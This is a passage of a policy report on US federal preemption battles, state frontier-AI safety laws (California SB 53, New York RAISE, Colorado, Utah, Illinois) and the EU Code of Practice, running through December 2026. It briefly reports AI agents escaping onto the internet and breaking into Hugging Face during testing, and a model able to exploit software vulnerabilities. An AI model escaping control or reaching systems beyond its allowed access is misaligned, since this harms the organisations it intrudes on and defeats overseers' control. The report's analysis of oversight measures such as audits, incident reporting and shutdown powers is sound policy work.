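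That November, Trump asked Congress to put preemption into the annual defence bill or pass it separately. Several Republicans objected that this would violate states' rights, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill wasn't the best place for it. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), which supported preemption, concluded that a separate bill would probably not get the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster.

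Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify such laws and refer some of them to the task force.

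Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge those laws in court and may put conditions on funding where Congress has allowed it. But SB 53 stays enforceable until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws was still stalled in May.

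The order's supporters can point to one possible success, in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which was not a safety-plan mandate, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. This suggests that a lawsuit can put pressure on a legislature before anyone wins it, though Colorado's lawmakers may have had other reasons.

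On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page framework recommending AI legislation to Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (2026) quotes it as saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, and would still decide where data centres go and how their own agencies buy AI. A federal statute along these lines would probably end all three state plan mandates, but it would need Democratic votes in the Senate, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI* (2026).

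The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comment on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The theory would be especially hard to apply to SB 53, because it has no federal scheme for frontier safety plans to conflict with.

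| Attempt | What it would do to state AI laws | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-bill moratorium, 2025 | Block them for ten years | Struck out by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Defence-bill proposal, late 2025 | Displace them by statute | Failed |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Challenge them in court; cut some broadband money | In force, but has displaced no state plan mandate |
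| White House framework, March 2026 | Urge Congress to displace those that govern AI development | A recommendation only |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Treat conflicting laws as already displaced | Still a proposal |

### The change of course after Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The news "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington", according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal scholar Charlie Bullock saw a remarkable shift among senior officials. He argued that for months they had dismissed national security concerns about AI and had engaged with the issue mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

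By early May the administration was considering requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the review of new drugs. In mid-May, Trump abandoned an order that had more compulsory elements and a review period of up to 90 days. Technology executives had called to lobby against it, CPO Magazine reported.

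Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, invites developers to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) judged the final version more favourable to industry than the earlier one.

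The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several ways the reviews could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the government could define the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short. Whether the order covers a model depends on a classified test of hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify.

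Trump's order is weaker than Biden's because it requires nothing of companies. But officials could learn more under it, because they can test a model themselves before its release instead of relying on the developer's results. A nonbinding accord with the heads of AI companies followed in September.

The administration did not always wait for consent, however. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such an intervention can be stronger than anything in SB 53, but it gives other developers little idea of what they must do to avoid the same treatment.

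### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Its frontier provisions borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). They covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and reviews by independent verification organisations. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, and Congress could have extended the ban.

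Two of the draft's main sections on developers' duties would also have expired after three years. If Congress had passed the draft in late 2026, they would have ended in late 2029, under the president who takes office in January 2029. Opponents could then have ended these duties by blocking renewal, without assembling the majority needed to repeal a permanent statute. The states could presumably have enforced their own laws again once the ban lapsed, though they might have lost the staff who knew how to do it.

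The reaction to the ban was hostile. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states also opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good.

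The sponsors then split the package into separate bills. They introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and by September it was awaiting a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The table shows whom the bill would cover, based on its text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Each group would also have the duties of the groups above it in the table.

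| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety plan; a yearly audit of compliance; registration; summaries of internal-use risk every three months |
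| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Continuing review of whether the plan is adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test would cover a start-up that has raised billions but sells little, while the states' revenue test would not. Most of the plan's required topics and the 30-day deadline for justifying a material change come from the state laws. The list of critical safety incidents is broader than the states' and includes any loss of control of a model and any theft of its weights, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face incident would therefore probably have qualified. In a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited that week's escape as the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

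**Minimum requirements and adequacy.** The bill goes beyond a pure plan mandate in two ways. First, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety plans. These could rule out the weak plan described earlier, with its single high threshold for biological weapons. The drafting leaves some doubt about enforcement, because the section imposing fines doesn't mention the minimum requirements. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, assumes that plans must meet them.

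Second, licensed outside organisations would judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough, which Illinois's audits will not do. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. If a reviewer finds that a developer's safeguards fail this test and recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The reviewer then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer sends the opinion to Commerce. The bill sets fines for refusing access or failing to respond, but no separate fine for inadequate safeguards. Commerce's rules might make some corrections compulsory.

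**Emergency orders.** If the danger is imminent, the reviewer must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and later go to a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

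This would be much more power than any state official has under the three plan mandates. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer improvise a suspension on that ground, as one may have done with Anthropic.

Much of the bill's strictness would depend on Commerce, so a new administration could change it. A new under secretary could relax, by rule, demanding minimum requirements set by a predecessor. The under secretary could also release companies from the law by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them below the figures Congress set. The duty to undergo adequacy reviews begins a year after Commerce licenses the first reviewer with capacity for the work, so an administration could keep that duty from starting by licensing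 nobody.

State attorneys general who opted in could sue developers under the federal law, which would provide some protection. In a paper on the earlier draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that shared enforcement meant the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". But if the US attorney general sued first, states could not sue over the same violations while that case was pending. An administration could therefore head off a tougher state case by bringing a mild one first.

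Section 9 would forbid states to adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The word "new" might let a state argue that its existing law survives. General laws would still apply, so California could probably have brought its unfair competition and public nuisance claims against OpenAI even with Section 9 in force.

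Unlike the June draft, the bill has no expiry date for the ceiling or the federal duties. The ceiling would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year before they needed a federal plan. California could therefore lose the power to enforce SB 53 months before anything replaced it. In a statement published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready.

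Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, although the June draft had protected both employees and contractors.

### Trahan's revision and the new majorities

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026).

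Sixteen days later, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum instead of a maximum, leaving more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

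The table shows how a federal ceiling and a federal floor would each affect four state rules, assuming that the revised bill keeps the duties in the July version and that courts compare the laws provision by provision.

| State rule | Federal counterpart | Under a ceiling | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California gives developers 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Displaced | Displaced, because it is weaker |
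| All three states require a plan from a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue, even if it spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years | No plan required | Displaced, so the company needs no plan | Probably survives |
| California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them | Covers only transparency reports | Probably displaced | Probably survives |
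| New York fines repeat violations up to $3 million each | Up to $1 million a day | Displaced | Unclear, because the state fine is higher for a short breach and lower for a long one |

The last row shows why a floor could lead to lawsuits. Someone has to decide which rule is more protective. If courts compared whole laws instead of single provisions, California's law could fail because of its slow incident deadline, and the state would also lose its broader ban on misleading statements.

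Also in November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Beyer also co-chairs a new bipartisan AI safety caucus with more than two dozen House members.

The new majorities don't guarantee a law. Bills that the current Congress fails to pass will expire in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. On a party-line vote, Senate Democrats will be four short of the 60 votes they need to end a filibuster. President Trump could also veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

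### How much party control explains

President Trump's revocation of Biden's order is the clearest case of a change of party ending a safety duty. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, and nothing had happened to discredit the duty.

In March the White House was telling Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, but by May, after Anthropic announced Mythos, it was considering federal clearance of new models. Party control can't explain the shift, because the same president was in office, his party held both chambers, and no election took place in between. The announcement is the most plausible cause, since the debate and the eventual order both centred on the hacking ability Mythos had shown.

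Mythos had less influence on the form of the policy. Trump had favoured light rules before it and signed a voluntary order after it. CPO Magazine's account suggests that lobbying by technology companies helped defeat the more compulsory version, and these companies lobby Democratic presidents too. How a Democratic administration would have responded to Mythos is unknown, so the order's voluntary form is only weak evidence about the effect of the president's party.

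Preemption has divided Republicans in Congress from one another as well as from Democrats. Almost every senator of both parties voted against the 2025 moratorium, and a Republican proposed the decisive amendment. Trahan, a Democrat, co-sponsored two versions of preemption that would have stopped states from going further. Voters are less divided than the fights in Washington suggest. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier in 2026 in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

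The reason for Trahan's change from a ceiling to a floor is less clear. It came soon after an election that meant Democrats would not need Republican votes to pass a bill in the next House, so a Democrat who had accepted the ceiling to get a bipartisan bill would no longer need to. But it also followed months of disclosures about escaped AI agents, and California had sued OpenAI three days earlier. Those events plausibly explain the broader incident reporting. The election is a likelier explanation for the floor, because the escapes supported a strict national rule as much as separate state ones.

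### One national rule or stricter state laws

The case for a single national rule is strongest for dangers that no state can contain. A developer trains a frontier model once and may release it everywhere, so one state's safeguards, or lack of them, affect people in all the others. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that it can use to test models. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah whose frontier AI bill failed after the White House opposed it, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants states to keep authority over matters such as children's safety and fraud, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

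Industry groups put more weight on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

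These figures cover state AI laws of every kind, so they are a poor guide to the cost of three similar plan mandates, which a company can largely satisfy with one document. Reason's argument that a patchwork shuts out small companies is also weak here, since the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The cost argument could become stronger if the laws diverge. New York is already considering audits and much larger fines, and Utah may take up its bill again. The lawyer Andy Jung said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that preemption becomes harder the longer Congress waits. His later article, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), argues that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise.

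States can answer that they acted while Congress did not, and that the federal bills copy their work. They can also amend a law faster than Congress usually does when the technology changes. Fiefia said of a proposed limit on state laws, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The ceiling in the July bill would have no end date. Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. He argued that courts could resolve the few remaining direct conflicts if the federal law were strong enough.

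The best reason to keep stricter state laws is that federal policy has been unstable. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, while California passed SB 53 under a hostile administration and still enforces it. Congress could give the federal government sole emergency power to halt a model nationwide and still let states keep their own rules on plans, audits and incident reports. Shared enforcement of a single federal standard would be a weaker protection, because if a new under secretary relaxed the minimum requirements for safety plans, a state attorney general could enforce only the relaxed version.

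## What state lawmakers and governors cut, kept and added

State lawmakers and governors also rewrote their AI rules between 2024 and 2026, mostly before the rules took effect and without a change of government. California and New York mostly kept rules about process, such as a duty to write a safety plan, and dropped rules about outcomes, such as a ban on releasing a dangerous model. Colorado and Utah did not follow this pattern.

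### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have combined a planning requirement with rules about means and results. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, build in a way to shut their models down fully and hire outside auditors, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers intended to train a covered model.

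The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes these duties and lists what legislators later removed from SB 53. The table compares the two bills.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 when the committee first passed it | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required | Required | Required of large developers |
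| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | None |
| Financial test for the main duties | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Who can change the coverage | A state board, by regulation | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
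| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence under SB 1047 would have been $100 million, 100 times the maximum under SB 53.

Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so it does not address the first objection. It differs more from SB 1047 in how much it required of developers, so strictness probably mattered more to the outcome than scope.

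Legislators then removed provisions from SB 53 to address its opponents' concerns, and many of these were rules about process. Besides the audits, they dropped requirements to publish risk assessments for internal models and to report some incidents that had caused no harm, along with protection for contractors who report problems. These cuts suggest that process rules aren't safe from removal just because they let the developer decide how much risk to accept.

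### New York: the RAISE Act before and after the governor's changes

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators then pass a second bill changing it, a procedure called a chapter amendment. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act unless its entire text was replaced with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept some of his own provisions.

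The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not survive. The other main cuts were these:

- **Fines.** The amendment cut the maximums by 90%. The June version had allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that.
- **Coverage.** The original act applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The plan duty now depends on the developer's revenue instead.
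- **Distilled models.** The act no longer expressly covers smaller models that developers train to imitate a larger one.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment delayed enforcement until January 2027.

New York's amendments removed an outcome rule but kept the safety plan and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Some changes made the law stricter. The original act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, while the amended one uses California's lower figure of more than 50 people. New York also gained an AI office, paid for by the developers it oversees, that can write rules and add reporting duties later.

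As in California, lawmakers had already removed some process rules. The first draft required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but lawmakers cut both provisions before the June vote. Bores's office said state labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

### Colorado and Utah: planning duties that failed

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It applied to businesses that use such systems as well as those that build them. It was not a frontier law, but it contained planning duties similar to those in a safety-plan mandate. Businesses would have had to assess the impact of their high-risk systems and run a programme to manage the risks. The act also imposed a general duty of care.

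Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act in May 2024 after publicly asking legislators to revisit it. They postponed its start from February to June 2026, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*. On May 14, 2026, before the act took effect, Polis signed a replacement that removed the duty of care, risk management programme and impact assessments, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026).

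From January 2027, businesses must instead tell people when they use an automated system for an important decision. If the result is bad for the person, the business must explain it within 30 days. People can also ask for corrections to their data and for a human to review the decision. The 2024 act gave companies a reason to plan voluntarily by offering legal protection to those that followed recognised AI risk frameworks. The new law removes that protection, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

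Colorado began its retreat before xAI and the US Justice Department sued, though the lawsuits did put pressure on the state. Polis had objected to the act from the start, and in autumn 2025 he set up the working group whose proposal legislators adopted largely intact. xAI sued in April 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

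Utah's HB 286 is closer to the frontier laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that large frontier developers publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. A developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users and could foreseeably reach children would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent.

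On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", Broadband Breakfast reported. The bill died in the Senate. Utah's Republicans faced pressure from a president of their own party, who wanted states to stay out of regulating AI development. That objection applied as much to a bill that relied on plans and reports, like Utah's, as to one with a release ban.

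In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result suggests that opposing the White House on AI did him little harm with Republican voters. It is weaker evidence that they wanted his bill, since many issues and local loyalties affect how people vote in primaries. Fiefia was also known for a law that lets people move their data between social media services.

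### What states added in 2026

In 2026, Illinois legislators adopted the outside audits that California and New York had dropped a year earlier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) sets out what each audit report must contain. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures, disclose conflicts of interest and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in July. The audits don't begin until 2028, so it isn't yet clear whether the companies will still support them once they bear the cost.

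A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backed the bill and OpenAI backed a narrower version, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted.

**OpenAI's request.** In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The proposed definition of a serious incident was narrow and would apparently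 exclude an agent that escaped onto the internet without threatening anyone's confidential data.

OpenAI also published the request late, ten days before California's legislative session ended on August 31. The governor's advisers were still recommending wider incident reporting in November, and SB 53 had not changed by early December.

**Newsom's laws and orders.** California's business groups had opposed mandatory audits partly because there were few AI auditors and no agreed standards for their work. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that address this objection. SB 813 provides for state standards for AI auditors, and AB 1405 creates a registry of them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both, but neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Another California law enacted that month, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety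 audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators, a shutdown capability and reports of a wider range of incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that some of these ideas had been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier. In the weeks before the order, companies had disclosed more escapes by AI agents, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Newsom is also likely to run for president in 2028, which gives him a political reason to respond to public alarm.

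The agencies' 85-page report appeared on November 18. The main proposals come from the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*:

- The state, instead of each company, would set baseline safety standards.
- Licensed auditors would test models during training, development and deployment. The state might assign the auditors itself, so that they would not depend on developers for work.
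- Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a developer refused to act.
- Officials could limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors.
- Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- Whistleblower protection would cover contractors and former employees.

Several proposals would restore provisions that were cut earlier. SB 1047 required outside audits and a shutdown capability, and the first version of SB 53 protected contractors. State safety standards would also limit how much risk developers could choose to accept.

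None of these proposals was law by early December. On December 1 Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills passed. Such an order can prepare officials to enforce new duties, but developers will not owe those duties until the legislature acts.

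### Whether process rules outlast outcome rules

The table brings the cases together. "Control" means party control of the state's governorship and legislature.

| Case | Who governed | Had control changed? | What was cut | What survived or was added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 to SB 53, 2024–25 | Newsom and a Democratic legislature | No | Release ban, shutdown capability, audits, higher fines | Safety plan, transparency reports, incident reports |
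| New York, RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Hochul and a Democratic legislature | No | Release ban, 90% of the maximum fines, distilled models | Safety plan and 72-hour reports; new AI office |
| Colorado, AI Act, 2024–26 | Polis and a Democratic legislature | No | Duty of care, risk management programme, impact assessments | Notice, explanations, corrections and human review |
| Utah, HB 286, 2026 | A Republican governor and legislature | No | The whole bill | Nothing |
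| Illinois, SB 315, 2026 | Pritzker and a Democratic legislature | No | No major cut identified | Safety plan, with yearly audits added |
| California, autumn 2026 | Newsom and a Democratic legislature | No; new governor from January 2027 | Nothing | Standards and a registry for auditors; stricter rules only proposed |

None of these changes followed a change of party control in the state. Newsom, Hochul and Polis each reshaped a law or bill under pressure from industry, lawsuits or events. The most important change of government was in Washington, where the Trump administration opposed Utah's bill and joined the legal challenge to Colorado's act.

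The claim that rules about process outlast rules about outcomes is true in a narrow sense. Both release bans failed, while California, New York and Illinois all require a safety plan. But New York's choice was hardly independent of California's, because Hochul reportedly demanded California's text. Neither the bans nor Colorado's planning duties took effect, so these cases show which rules survive bargaining but provide almost no evidence about which last longer once companies have to obey them.

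The cuts track the burden on developers more closely. Lawmakers and governors kept duties that developers could meet largely with existing documents, and cut many that would have cost more or exposed developers to outside judgement. Audits and impact assessments are process rules, but they are expensive and can reveal embarrassing problems. A release ban can cost a developer far more than either. Utah is the exception, since its plan would have added little to what large developers were already doing for California.

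### Why the planning duties have survived so far

The frontier plans may well have survived because they required little new work from developers. The eight developers most likely to fall under SB 53 already had public safety frameworks when Newsom signed it. Colorado's planning duties would have applied to many employers, landlords and lenders, most of which probably had no similar document to reuse.

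Industry support explains less. Anthropic backed SB 53, but Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against it and said they preferred federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI publicly supported the law after it had passed, which could make repeal less likely but can't explain why California adopted the mandate. OpenAI's change of position may also be smaller than it looks. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that the company's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones but did not mention SB 53 by name.

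SB 53 may also have survived because it has cost companies little, so they have little reason to spend money fighting it. No fine under the law is publicly known, and the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger its reporting duty. If this explanation is right, opposition should grow once the attorney general wins a large penalty or legislators adopt the November proposals.

The simplest explanation is that too little time has passed. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to start. A law with a 5% chance each year of repeal or major change would have about a 95% chance of lasting eleven months without either, and at a 20% yearly risk the chance would still be about 82%. SB 53's survival so far is therefore only weak evidence that it is durable, and it is too early to separate the effects of low cost and weak enforcement.

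### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats flipped six governorships in November 2026, which gave them 30 and their first majority since 2011, according to Lau and colleagues. They also took full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states are now under full Democratic control, as the states that passed the three frontier laws were. But the results alone don't show that more mandates will follow, because Lau and colleagues mention campaign promises about data centres and digital surveillance and none about safety plans.

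The new attorneys general could affect AI companies sooner than the new governors, because they can use existing consumer protection laws. A change of party will not necessarily make them tougher. Texas had already joined the multistate demand that OpenAI preserve its records and halt unsafe testing.

Democrat Xavier Becerra won California's governorship and takes office in January 2027. During the campaign, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to Newsom's proposals, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). Hilton called the shutdown requirement "a gimmick" but said AI needed more regulation and that he, too, would convene an expert panel. The election was therefore not a clear choice between keeping the mandate and repealing it.

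Becerra became more specific after the election. In November he called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he would move quickly with the legislature to enact "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That list covers most of the report's main proposals but leaves out the power to limit AI that designs its successors. His supporters may press him for different policies. Encode AI, a sponsor of SB 53, donated to his campaign, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, endorsed him.

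The new legislature convenes on December 7, and Newsom would like it to pass the AI bills in a special session so that they take effect sooner. Wolffe thought Becerra was more likely than Newsom to call one, if Becerra decides it is needed, because Newsom has so little of his term left.

Becerra has less influence over the existing mandate. His spokesman promised in September that he would ensure the state's AI safety laws are "actively enforced". As governor he will oversee the Office of Emergency Services and can propose money for more expert staff there. But the attorney general, whom Californians elect separately, will still decide whether to sue.

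## Plan duties in the European Union, South Korea and the United Kingdom

The European Union, South Korea and the United Kingdom all changed governments within 13 months of the Seoul summit of May 2024. The EU already had a binding law when a new Commission took office. South Korea's legislature passed its law after impeaching the president and before voters elected a successor. The United Kingdom had only voluntary promises from companies, and it still has no statute.

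### How the EU's AI Act leads to a safety plan

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its strictest rules for AI models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists four duties for their providers: notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ figure.

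The Code of Practice adds a requirement to write a safety plan, which these duties do not expressly include. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they meet the Act's binding duties. The plan is voluntary, because providers can decline to sign and prove compliance in another way.

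California punishes a company for breaking its own plan. In Europe, breaking the plan is not automatically a breach of the Act, and a provider that fully follows a weak plan could still fail in its duty to mitigate risk. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

### What a European safety framework must contain

A signatory's framework must describe when the company will test a model during its life, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and who is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, which California does not require.

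The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of it. It then has five business days to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy. The table compares the Code's main requirements with California's.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
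| Who sees the plan | The public, apart from redactions | The AI Office in full; the public gets a summary only where necessary to assess or mitigate risk |
| Review | Every year | Every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if the plan may be inadequate or the company may not be following it |
| Changes to the plan | Justify material changes within 30 days | Record how and why in a changelog for every update |
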